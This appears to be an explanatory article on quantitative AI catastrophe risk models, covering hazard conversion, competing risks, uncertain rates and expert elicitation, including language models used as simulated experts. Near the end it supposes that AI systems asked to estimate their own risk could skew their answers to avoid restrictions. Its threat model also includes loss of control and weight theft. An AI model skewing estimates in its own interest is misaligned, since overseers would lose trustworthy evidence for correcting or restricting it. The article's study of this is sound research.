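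|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Fault tree with decision nodes | Anyone able to intervene | No probabilities |
| Saklakov | MDP with two absorbing states | The AI system | Illustrative values |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Continuous-time game | Two firms | Conditions on unspecified parameters |
| Gan, one frontier | Hazard model | A regulator | Assumed, or fitted to the AI Futures Project's example |
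| Gan, racing labs | Hazard model with a contest | Three labs | The same, plus a fit to an assumed research share |
| Gan, two countries | Two hazard models with an agreement game | Two governments | The same, plus chosen payoffs |

None of the entries in the last column is an expert elicitation. The only MDP in the ordinary sense has the AI as its decision-maker. The models in which a regulator or government makes the decisions don't include theft of weights or recoverable loss of control. A continuous-time Markov chain uses the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates, but these come from one person, not from a structured elicitation with several experts.

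Another search for an MDP of AI catastrophe with elicited transition probabilities found none. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the search was a single query to one large preprint archive, where a model commissioned by a company or government might never appear.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits p(doom), the overall probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, into four component probabilities. Its authors knew of no one who had elicited expert estimates of the four, so they used rough guesses, chosen to agree with the overall figures that well-known researchers had given. Those figures range from 0% for Yann LeCun through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the four components can be adjusted to match any of them.

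## Turning a stated probability into a per-step probability

The five-state example needs the probability for a single quarter, but experts rarely give estimates for such short periods. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 AI experts, asked about the next five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* gives them for a century. The modeler therefore has to convert these estimates to quarterly probabilities.

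The usual conversion takes one line of algebra, but it assumes that the danger is constant over time, that only one kind of event can happen, and that the rate is known. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI risk, and if any of them is wrong, the per-step probability can change a lot.

### A constant hazard

Let λ be the hazard rate. In a very short time dt, an event that has not happened yet happens with probability λ·dt. If S(t) is the chance that it has still not happened at time t, then

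S(t + dt) = S(t) · (1 − λ·dt), so dS/dt = −λS, and S(t) = e^(−λt)

The probability p of the event within a period of length t, and the hazard that corresponds to a stated p, are therefore

p = 1 − e^(−λt) and λ = −ln(1 − p) / t

For a step that is one nth of the period, these combine into

p(step) = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

The last formula also follows without calculus. Surviving a year means surviving four quarters in a row, so the product of the four equal quarterly survival probabilities must equal the yearly one.

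A 20% annual probability corresponds to a hazard of −ln 0.8 = 0.223 per year, or 0.0558 per quarter, so the quarterly probability is 1 − e^(−0.0558), about 5.4%. Dividing 20% by four gives 5%, which compounds to only 18.5% over the year. The error grows with the probability. A 90% chance over a decade corresponds to 5.6% a quarter, but dividing by forty gives 2.25%, which compounds to about 60%.

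In their tutorial for health modellers, *Estimating Transition Probabilities from Published Evidence*, Gidwani and Russell (2020) warn that published "rates" are sometimes probabilities. An AI researcher who puts the risk at "20% a year" could mean an annual probability of 20%, or an annual hazard rate of 0.2, which gives a probability of 18.1% a year and 4.9% a quarter.

The length of the period can be unclear too. To someone answering in mid-2026, "by 2030" might mean three and a half years or four and a half, so a 1% probability works out at 0.29% or 0.22% a year. Gidwani and Russell discuss a similar problem with medical studies that report only an average follow-up time, and suggest running the model with several different periods to see whether the results change.

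### When another event may come first

In the five-state example, an episode of loss of control has a 30% chance per quarter of ending in recovery and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. An expert who believes these numbers could give two correct answers when asked for the chance of catastrophe within a year.

One is the chance that this episode ends in catastrophe within four quarters, given that people may recover control first:

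10% × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216) = 21.8%

The other probability is the chance of a catastrophe within the year if recovery were impossible. With constant hazards, a 60% chance of staying in the state for a quarter means a total hazard of −ln 0.6 = 0.511 per quarter. One exit in four is a catastrophe, so the hazard of catastrophe is 0.128 per quarter, or 0.511 over the year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.511) = 40%.

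Statisticians call this situation *competing risks*. For two events A and B with constant hazards, the chance that A happens within time t and comes first is

λ(A) / (λ(A) + λ(B)) × [1 − e^(−(λ(A) + λ(B))t)]

The question "How likely is catastrophe within a year of losing control?" does not specify which of two answers the expert should give, and one is nearly twice the other.

The ordinary conversion fails with either of them. It converts the 21.8% to 6.0% a quarter instead of 10%, and the matching one-year chance of recovery, 65.3%, to 23.2% instead of 30%. In a model with these converted numbers, the episode has only a 15.3% chance of ending in catastrophe within a year, although the analyst started from 21.8%. The eventual risk from Normal drops from 20.6% to 18.8%.

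The 40% figure gives the right hazard. But converting the two hazards into quarterly probabilities separately gives 12.0% for catastrophe and 31.8% for recovery, which add up to more than the true 40% chance of leaving the state. This is because the conversion double-counts the quarters in which both events would have happened.

The remedy is to convert the total chance of leaving the state, then divide it between the two outcomes. After a year, 13.0% of episodes are still running. The fourth root of that is 60%, so 40% of running episodes end each quarter. One in four of those endings is a catastrophe, which recovers the original 10% and 30%. This works as long as the two hazards keep the same ratio and the expert's figures count only the first exit from the state.

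Gidwani and Russell show the size of the error with data on 124 good candidates for a heart transplant. After three years, 92 had received a transplant, 23 had died and 9 were still waiting. If each outcome is converted separately to an annual probability, the model predicts 85 transplants, fewer than 16 deaths and 23 people still waiting after three years. Converting the total chance of leaving the waiting list, and then dividing it between the two outcomes, gives annual probabilities of 46.6% for a transplant and 11.7% for death, which reproduce the study's counts. Chhatwal and Elbasha (2011), in *Transformation of Transition Rates and Probabilities in Discrete-Time Markov Chains*, had already pointed out that the widely used formula ignores competing risks.

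A chain of events adds another complication, because two moves can fall within one step. Jones, Epstein and García-Mochón (2017), in *A Procedure for Deriving Formulas to Convert Transition Rates to Probabilities*, give the general solution. Put the hazards in a matrix Q, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and choose the diagonal entries so that every row adds up to zero. The table of probabilities for a step of length t is then the matrix exponential

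P(t) = e^(Qt) = I + Qt + (Qt)²/2! + (Qt)³/3! + …

where I is the table in which nothing moves. In the five-state example, the chance of going from Normal to Catastrophe within one quarter is zero. If roughly the same hazards acted continuously, it would be about 0.07%, because a theft or a loss of control could lead to catastrophe before the quarter was over. Shorter steps make this discrepancy smaller, at the price of a longer calculation.

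Converting a table with long steps into one with shorter steps may be impossible. Gidwani and Russell mention that the standard matrix method can produce negative or even complex "probabilities". If the five-state table described yearly steps, no quarterly table could reproduce it, because quarterly steps would allow a theft in spring to lead to a catastrophe in autumn, while the yearly table gives a zero chance of getting from Normal to Catastrophe within the year. It is safer to build the table from hazards than to try to break down a table of annual probabilities.

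### Hazards that change over time

Few people who worry about AI think the danger is the same every year. If the hazard λ varies, the probability is still 1 − e^(−H), where the cumulative hazard H is the integral of λ over the period.

One stated probability fixes H, the area under the hazard curve, and leaves the shape of the curve completely open. Someone has to state the shape as a separate assumption. (Gan's fitted hazard curves, for instance, use one target for the shape and another for the scale.)

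The continuous-time Markov chain built on Ord's estimates uses his probabilities for eleven kinds of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Its builder gives each risk a shape over time, only as a demonstration, and works out the hazard that reproduces Ord's figure. For unaligned AI, Ord's figure is 10%, the stated shape is a risk that doubles every five years, and the printed hazard is 7.14 × 10⁻⁶ × 2^(0.2t) per year.

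These do not fit together. For a hazard of a · 2^(kt), the total over a century is

H = ∫ a · 2^(kt) dt from 0 to 100 = a · (2^(100k) − 1) / (k · ln 2)

Doubling every five years means k = 0.2, so

H = 7.14 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,048,575 / 0.1386 = 54.0

and the probability of catastrophe, 1 − e^(−54), is as good as certain. Doubling every ten years means k = 0.1, which gives

H = 7.14 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,023 / 0.0693 = 0.1054

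and a probability of 10.0%. The printed starting value therefore belongs to a ten-year doubling time. With a five-year one it would have to be 1.39 × 10⁻⁸, about 500 times smaller.

The mistake is probably confined to that row. The chain's total risk over the century is 17.8%, which matches Ord's figures with AI risk at 10%. Its expected time until a catastrophe is 194 years, which also matches a ten-year doubling time if the AI hazard is held constant after year 100, as the chain's builder describes. A five-year doubling time with the corrected starting value would give about 148 years. The probability of an AI catastrophe over the century is 10% in both cases, so the 46-year difference comes entirely from the shape of the hazard curve.

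For the near future the shape matters far more. All of the following hazards give 10% over the century:

| Shape of the hazard | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every ten years | 5.1% | 9.7% | 10% |
| Constant | 1.0% | 5.1% | 10% |
| Doubles every ten years | 0.01% | 0.3% | 10% |
| Doubles every five years | 0.00003% | 0.01% | 10% |

These rows imply very different levels of security spending this decade, and Ord's 10% gives no basis for choosing one row over another.

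The shape of a risk over time also affects competing risks, because an early catastrophe is less likely to be preceded by another. In the chain, nuclear war and climate change each have a 0.1% probability over the century when taken alone, but nuclear risk peaks after a few decades while climate risk keeps doubling. Nuclear war therefore has a 0.095% chance of being the first catastrophe, compared with 0.088% for climate change. Eliminating nuclear war would reduce the total risk by only 0.082 percentage points, because some of the worlds that avoided it would later suffer a different catastrophe.

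Asking about several dates gives at least a rough shape. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert's probabilities are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, they are 1%, 5% and 10%. The hazard for each interval is the increase in −ln(1 − p) divided by the number of years. Counting from mid-2026 to the end of each year named gives these average annual hazards:

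| Period | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

With rapid progress, the hazard stays about level until 2050 and then halves, while with slow progress it more than doubles before falling. Assuming a constant hazard and using only the 10% for 2100 would give 0.6% by 2030 instead of 1%. These figures are medians of separate answers, so the curve may not match any single expert's view, and its shape within each interval is still unknown.

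The gap between the two columns suggests that much of the danger depends on capability. If the MDP has separate states for different levels of capability, each can have its own constant hazard. The overall hazard then rises as the process moves to higher levels, even though the transition probabilities stay fixed. The analyst needs a separate estimate of the speed of AI progress, which an expert's single figure for 2050 combines with the hazard at each level.

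Tying the hazard to the calendar rather than to capability can lead to bad advice about pauses. Suppose the hazard doubles every year because AI systems keep getting more capable, and a government stops capability progress for two years. A hazard tied to the date would still quadruple during the pause, while one tied to capability would stay constant.

### When the rate itself is uncertain

Suppose the annual probability of catastrophe is constant, but nobody knows what it is. It is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The average is 10.05%, and it is tempting to put that into the model and compound it for ten years:

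1 − (1 − 0.1005)¹⁰ = 65%

The right calculation compounds each rate separately and averages afterwards:

½ × (1 − 0.999¹⁰) + ½ × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = ½ × 1.0% + ½ × 89.3% = 45%

Compounding the average annual probability gives a ten-year risk of 65%, which is twenty percentage points too high. The two worlds are equally likely, and catastrophe within the decade is almost certain in the dangerous one and almost certain not to happen in the safe one, so the ten-year risk must be close to 50%. The 65% figure would be right if each year had an independent 50% chance of being dangerous.

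Another way to see it is that surviving is evidence. A year without a catastrophe is more likely if the rate is 0.1% than if it is 20%, so by Bayes' rule each such year makes the lower rate more probable:

| Year | Chance, at its start, that the rate is 20% | Risk during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10.05% |
| 2 | 44% | 8.9% |
| 6 | 25% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 12% | 2.5% |

Compounding the ten yearly risks gives 45% again. The average rate is right for the first year and too high for every later year.

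Converting a ten-year probability to an annual one also fails. If an expert with these beliefs says "45% over ten years", the constant-hazard formula gives 5.8% a year, which is too low for the first year and too high for the tenth. Over twenty years, the formula gives 70%, but the expert's beliefs imply 50%. If the rate is constant but unknown, percentiles of the annual probability, such as the median or the ends of a range, convert correctly to the same percentiles of the ten-year probability, but the mean does not.

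Medical statisticians know this effect from clinical trials. In *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) describe a group of patients in which an undiscovered gene gives half a hazard of 0.5 and the other half a hazard of 0.1. The group's hazard starts at 0.3. By time 5, only 12% of the survivors are high-risk patients and the group's hazard has fallen to about 0.15, although no patient's own hazard has changed. They add that the effect is smaller when events are rare or the hazards differ less. With annual probabilities of 0.1% and 2% instead of 0.1% and 20%, averaging the two ten-year risks gives 9.6% and compounding the average annual probability gives 10.0%, a difference that would rarely matter.

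Because there is only one world, the falling risk in the AI example reflects a change in belief, while the actual danger stays the same. When the median hazard in expert forecasts halves after 2050, the experts may expect the world to have become safer by then, or they may think a world that lasts until 2050 was probably never very dangerous. Ord's 10% is ambiguous in the same way. If it reflects a small chance of living in a very dangerous world, spreading it over the century at a known rate overstates the risk to those who survive the first few decades. Disagreement between experts widens the spread of possible rates and raises the separate problem of how to combine their estimates.

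The effect carries over to discounting, because a constant chance per step that everything ends works like a discount factor. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, notes that exponential discounting is right when the hazard is known and constant, but that people in experiments behave as if the hazard fell with the length of the delay. An analyst who uses a fixed γ to represent an uncertain risk of extinction will give too little weight to the distant future.

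In a simulation, the analyst can correct this by drawing the rate once at the start of each run, keeping it for the whole run, and averaging the results across runs. Drawing a new rate every year gives 65% again. In an MDP, the analyst can make two copies of each state, one for a dangerous world and one for a safe world. Because the decision-maker cannot tell which world is real, the model becomes partially observable, and survival updates the decision-maker's belief about which world it is, as an alarm would.

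That update must account for what the decision-maker did. If a precaution halves both annual rates, a year without a catastrophe lowers the chance of being in the dangerous world from 50% to 47%, compared with 44% without the precaution. A developer who has been careful for ten years without a catastrophe has therefore learned less about the danger of being careless than they might think.

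## Asking experts for the probabilities

An analyst can convert a probability only after an expert has stated one, and the answer depends heavily on how the analyst asks.

In most versions of structured elicitation, the experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. The analyst turns their final numbers into probability distributions. For example, experts could use this procedure to estimate the chance of moving from Normal to Weights stolen, which is 3% per quarter in the five-state example.

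### Writing the question

A question is clear enough if someone who knew everything that happened could answer it without asking what the analyst meant. Decision analysts call this the clarity test. "How likely is it that somebody steals a frontier AI model?" fails it. The following version should pass:

> It is 1 January 2027. Nobody outside Company A has a copy of the weights of its most capable model, and none of its AI systems is out of control as the briefing defines it. Until 31 March the company keeps its present security measures, which the briefing lists, and adds none. How likely is it that in those three months an outside party obtains a complete, working copy of those weights without the company's permission? Thefts with an employee's help count, and so do thefts that nobody notices at the time. Copies of older models do not count, nor do new models that someone trains on this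 model's answers.

This wording specifies the starting state (no theft so far, nothing out of control), the action (carry on as before), the time step and the event. The last three sentences cover borderline cases, which experts would otherwise decide for themselves.

The vague version leaves all of that open. Suppose that five companies each face a 3% chance of theft per quarter, independently of one another, and that their alarms catch half of all thefts. Experts who agree on every one of these facts could still give any of the following answers to the vague question:

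| What the expert takes the question to mean | Answer |
|---|---|
| Company A, next quarter, and the company notices | 1.5% |
| Company A, next quarter, noticed or not | 3% |
| Company A, next year | 11.5% |
| Any of the five companies, next quarter | 14.1% |
| Any of the five companies, next year | 45.6% |

The highest answer is thirty times the lowest. An analyst who received all five answers would probably conclude that the experts disagree about AI security, when they have only interpreted the question differently.

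The transition probability has to cover unnoticed thefts, since the thief has the weights either way. But on 1 April even the company may not know whether a theft took place, so the answer may be impossible to score. The analyst can add a second question about thefts that become public by a certain date. The model doesn't need that number, but people can check it once the date has passed.

The question also differs slightly from the transition table. The table gives the state at the end of the quarter, but the question includes thefts that lead to another state before then. With the example's numbers, the difference is about a tenth of a percentage point, which an analyst can safely ignore.

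### Training the experts

Answering the theft question requires people who know both how skilled intruders work and how AI companies guard their models. Few people know both, and some of them work for the companies, which gives them a stake in the answer. Many will never have had to express what they know as a probability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, gave their cybersecurity experts forecasting advice and simple practice exercises. They also brought in superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, to question the experts' reasoning.

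Before that, they had checked whether one of their expert reviewers was reading critically. They sent him twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. The check covered only one person, and spotting a bad number is easier than producing a good one, but it takes almost no effort and more studies could use it.

Training helps less with a few habits that almost everyone has. *Anchoring* is staying too close to a number the expert has already seen, such as a colleague's estimate. *Overconfidence* produces ranges that are too narrow. *Availability* is judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, so theft seems likelier in the week after a famous break-in. People also neglect the conditions in a question. An expert asked about Company A with its current security may think that the company would surely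 improve it after a scare, and then estimate the risk for the improved company.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the *Delphi* method in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and write down their reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, the experts revise their answers, and this continues until the answers settle. Experts can't anchor on a colleague's number when they first answer, and they don't have to defer to the most senior person because the summary is anonymous. However, the summary gives everyone a new anchor, the group average, so the answers may converge without anyone learning anything.

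Delphi studies are slow. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, say a typical three-round study takes three to four months. They also mention an American risk assessment of five nuclear plants that involved several hundred experts and took several years.

*IDEA*, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate, is a modified Delphi method in which the experts talk to each other. They answer alone, discuss the answers, and then revise alone. The discussion is for clearing up ambiguous wording and sharing evidence. The experts don't have to agree, because the analyst combines their final answers mathematically.

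IDEA guards against overconfidence mainly by splitting each question into four. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then says how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. Starting with the extremes keeps the expert from anchoring the range on the best guess. The analyst can use the stated confidence to put everyone's ranges on the same scale, for instance by widening one expert's 60% range to match the others' 80% ranges.

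The *Sheffield Elicitation Framework* (SHELF), by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, starts with a written summary of the evidence, so that the experts don't rely only on the cases they remember. To guard against overconfidence, each expert privately sets plausible limits first, then a median and quartiles. The facilitator displays everyone's distributions and the group debates them. The group then agrees on the single distribution that a rational and impartial observer would hold after listening to the debate. A facilitator in the room is likely to notice when an expert is no longer assuming the stated conditions. But a group can assess only a few quantities a day, and a persuasive member can sway the result.

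None of the three can guarantee that experts answer the question they were asked. Written reasons are probably the best safeguard, because an expert who writes "they would have tightened security by then" reveals the mistake.

### From four numbers to a distribution

Suppose an expert's best guess for the theft question is 12% in the first round. In the discussion, it turns out she was thinking of a whole year. In the second round, she gives a lowest value of 1%, a highest value of 10% and a best guess of 3%, and she is 80% confident that the true value lies in that range.

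Murray and colleagues turn answers like this into *Beta distributions*, which cover the values from 0 to 1 and can lean strongly to either side. A Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, with

peak = (α − 1) / (α + β − 2) and mean = α / (α + β)

With α = 2 and β = 33.3, the distribution peaks at 3%, and 82% of the probability lies between 1% and 10%, close to what she said. But the mean is 5.7%, almost twice her best guess, because of the long upper tail.

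If her distribution reflects her beliefs, her probability of a theft in the next quarter, by 31 March, is the mean, 5.7%. An analyst who copied her 3% into the table would nearly halve that probability. Murray and colleagues point out that experts tend to report the most likely value instead of the average, so this problem will arise often. When a rate is uncertain, its mean is too high for later quarters, as 5.7% is here, so a simulation should draw one value and keep it for the whole run.

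### Two groups, two answers

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that used IDEA on one step of a cyberattack. In the scenario, a criminal group has tricked its way into a large company's systems and must now develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without a language model at 25%. The experts in the pilot estimated its chance of success with full access to a language model of a given ability.

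Murray and colleagues described that ability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises. They picked five exercises and, for each one, told the experts to assume it was the hardest the language model could solve. The researchers ranked the exercises by how long the fastest human team had needed.

They invited twenty experts, of whom eleven accepted and seven answered every question. They then removed the answers of two people who had misread the question, so the results for the hardest exercises come from five people. The workshop took two hours, with fifteen minutes for each exercise: seven and a half to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The experts worked in two groups. These are the averages of the second-round answers that the study published:

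| Hardest exercise the language model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Both groups saw the same material. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a language model that could solve the harder exercises would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development is messy, and that few criminals would know how to use a language model well.

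For the last exercise, the three people in Group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and both people in Group B answered 38%. Either group alone would have appeared to agree almost perfectly. The gap was visible only because Murray and colleagues had split the participants into two groups to keep the discussions small.

The discussion probably did correct some mistakes. In the first exercise, one member of Group B lowered their estimate from 75% to 30%. But for the last exercise, another member repeated the group's shared argument, writing that after the discussion they should think more about whether the exercise resembled a real network and less about how hard it was. It is impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether that expert had learned something or was just going along with the others. For a study of AI catastrophe, it would be sensible to deliberately run at least two separate groups.

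The wording also left participants unsure how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the language model could solve the exercise reliably or only once. In their later method, Murray and colleagues define "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Shuffling the exercises would easily fix this.

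Murray and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to 40–65%. The second range is wide mainly because two groups of experts interpreted the benchmark differently, so inviting more experts would not necessarily narrow it.

### Fifty questions about ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) models complete attacks rather than a single step of an attack. It builds nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading cyber power. In each, the expected annual damage is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

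Human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts had to estimate each of the scenario's ten uncertain quantities for five levels of AI ability, which makes fifty estimates. Each estimate consisted of a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and a confidence level, so the experts had to give 200 numbers per round, with written reasons. Superforecasters led an online discussion between the two rounds. Murray and colleagues say such a study takes weeks or months of the experts' spare time. To limit the burden, they didn't ask about steps that succeed at least 85% of the time even without AI.

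Experts estimated the chance of success at each step assuming that the previous step had succeeded, which is the Markov property on a small scale. This is harmless if an attacker can reach a step only by completing all the earlier ones. Otherwise it is an extra assumption, because two attackers at the same step may have got there with different levels of skill.

Next, Murray and colleagues fitted a distribution to every estimate. They used Beta distributions for probabilities and PERT distributions for quantities that can exceed 1, such as the number of attackers. A PERT distribution is a rescaled Beta distribution with a minimum a, a most likely value m, a maximum b and a mean of (a + 4m + b) / 6.

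They combined everything by *Monte Carlo simulation*, calculating the result many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and calculates the expected damage. Using one expert per run avoids mixing a pessimist's estimates with those of other experts. The spread of the results represents the experts' uncertainty about the averages and doesn't include chance variation from year to year.

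The experts differed a lot in how they handled uncertainty. One would expect an expert to give a wider range when their best guess is further from everyone else's. Murray and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which would be 1 for an expert whose ranges always widened with distance from the group. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it. They may still have been right, since the correlation compares their guesses with the group's and not with the truth.

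Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew with the AI's ability only for quantities. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may be fully explained by the fact that probabilities cannot exceed 1. The result therefore may not mean that experts would agree on the transitions of an MDP, which are all probabilities. Agreement in percentage points can also be misleading for rare events. If two experts put the chance of theft at 0.1% and 10%, their estimates are less than ten points apart, but the second is a hundred times the first.

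Some of the nine volunteers showed signs of inattention, even though they had months to think. One expert gave a figure only a third of the no-AI baseline on the sheet, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability.

The results have very long tails. In the human experts' distribution for ransomware, the average increase in damage from AI is higher than three quarters of the simulated values because a minority of extreme runs pulls it up.

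Language models supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios, and one cybersecurity expert reviewed them. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two they reduced it, partly because the baselines had wide, lopsided ranges, while the language models often gave narrow, symmetric ones. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the best guess doesn't change. Murray and colleagues call all their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

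### What an MDP would need

Murray and colleagues decided against using Markov models for their method because such models have large numbers of states and parameters that people can rarely observe. They chose a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which events affect the probabilities of which others, and used it without time steps. Leaving out time steps is reasonable for attacks within a single year, but it would not work for a policy carried out over decades, with recoveries and second chances.

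A small model can keep the experts' workload manageable. The five-state example has eleven probabilities, including those for stronger security, so each expert would give 44 numbers per round, compared with the 200 that each ransomware expert gave. Adding three levels of AI capability and a third action raises the count to 114 probabilities, or 456 numbers per round. Benchmark results could still help describe the capability levels to the experts.

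The form of the questions would have to change, because the probabilities in each row must add up to 1. Suppose an expert gives an episode of loss of control a 30% chance of ending in recovery this quarter, possibly as high as 70%, and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, possibly as high as 40%. If the analyst fits a separate distribution to each answer, some simulation runs will draw probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The analyst can avoid this by asking how likely the episode is to end this quarter and what share of the endings would be catastrophes, since any pair of answers to those questions gives a valid row. The conversion for competing risks splits the probabilities in the same way.

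A similar problem arises when experts estimate how an action changes a probability. They might estimate the chance of theft under present security and again under stronger security. If the simulation draws the two values independently, the chance of theft will be higher under stronger security in some runs. Asking experts what share of thefts the stronger security would prevent avoids this. If they answer one half, a 3% chance of theft under present security becomes 1.5% under stronger security, and the two values rise and fall together.

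Dependence between rows is harder to deal with. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It notes that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, and that this is rarely justified. Five parameters form ten pairs that might be related, but the eleven probabilities in the example form 55, too many to elicit one by one. Drawing all the values in a run from the same expert, as in the ransomware study, captures part of the dependence without extra elicitation. It represents one expert being more worried than another about everything, but not an expert's belief that if theft turns out to be easier than expected, loss of control probably will too.

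The hardest questions would be about states the world has never been in. An expert who considers loss of control very unlikely has to imagine that it has happened and estimate how it will end. If it has happened, AI systems are probably more capable, or developers more careless, than the expert currently believes. The estimate should account for this, but the expert could easily answer for today's systems and companies instead.

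If an expert replies that the answer depends on how control was lost, the analyst shouldn't immediately press for a single number, because the reply may be the best available evidence that the state needs to be split.

Workshop participants were unhappy that most current risk models describe a single moment, while attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Jackson and colleagues say that building such changes into a model is feasible but adds many parameters and much uncertainty. Participants also doubted that extra detail is worthwhile when the data are so poor, and warned that it can give a false sense of accuracy. An MDP can represent change over time, but the concerns about detail still apply, which is a reason to keep the model small and ask experts a few questions carefully.

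### Who should answer

Participants at the workshop discussed three kinds of estimators. Specialists give the most valid answers, but few of them understand both their own field and AI. Expert forecasters are easier to find, and some participants thought that good ones could match specialists on certain questions. Others doubted this for very technical questions, such as how much a given AI ability helps with a particular step of a cyberattack. Language models playing the part of experts are by far the cheapest option. Some participants worried about how new and untested this approach is, but there was also strong interest in finding out whether it works.

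Jackson and colleagues add that human experts also struggle without data to calibrate on. They think people rely so heavily on elicitation partly because existing tests of AI systems don't measure what risk models need. If they are right, better tests would improve the estimates more than choosing better experts would.

Lorenz and Fritz have done the most thorough testing of language models as experts. In their version of Delphi, a language model plays five people with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate with reasons, another copy of the model writes an anonymous summary, and the five then revise their estimates.

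Nobody knows the true probabilities that risk models need, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on known numbers. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks with published success rates for various AI agents, hid one result, and had the panel estimate it from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other results would have given errors of 12 to 20 points.

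This is impressive, but the task is much easier than estimating the chance of weight theft, because the panel could see how similar agents had performed, and no such list of examples exists for weight theft. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations within each type of task fell to 0.30, −0.22 and −0.40. Restoring the agents' names brought back most of the improvement, so the panels evidently knew which AI models were strong and placed the missing result accordingly. On one benchmark, the largest deviation came where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent in the list, so the panel had to extrapolate.

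The panels' ranges were also unreliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals. An MDP with uncertain transition probabilities needs the ranges as much as the best guesses.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. On the malware pilot, GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1 must therefore have differed from Group B by more than eleven points on average, so its closeness to Group A is little evidence of which group was right. In a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, both language models estimated about 65 millimetres by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human experts' 120.

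When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, both panels of simulated experts put the ransom payments too low. The information sheet said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied these numbers and started from $165,000, the average over all victims, but the question was only about victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human experts. Fixing such a misunderstanding with human experts would have meant calling them all back. For this reason alone, it seems worth testing every question on language models before human experts see it.

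It is doubtful that five simulated experts count as five separate opinions. In the first round of the ransomware study, different characters played by the same language model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After the discussion, the gap between characters shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. A panel of characters played by one model is closer to one expert answering five times, so its agreement is not evidence that it is right.

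A more basic objection is that the systems under assessment would be estimating their own risk, a problem Jackson and colleagues call epistemic circularity. Their answers reflect their training data, which may be biased or manipulated. As they become more capable and better at recognising when they are being evaluated, they might also skew their answers to suit their own goals. A system has no obvious stake in the chance that a burglar breaks in, but it could have a large one in the chance that AI systems escape human control, because a high estimate might lead people to restrict it.

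So far there is no consistent sign of this. In the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated a much smaller increase in risk than the human experts did, sometimes less than a tenth as large. But for the same scenario, Lorenz and Fritz found that once the AI was very capable, Claude Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases in the numbers of attackers and attacks than the humans did. However, neither study included a question whose answer could affect what happened to the model answering it.

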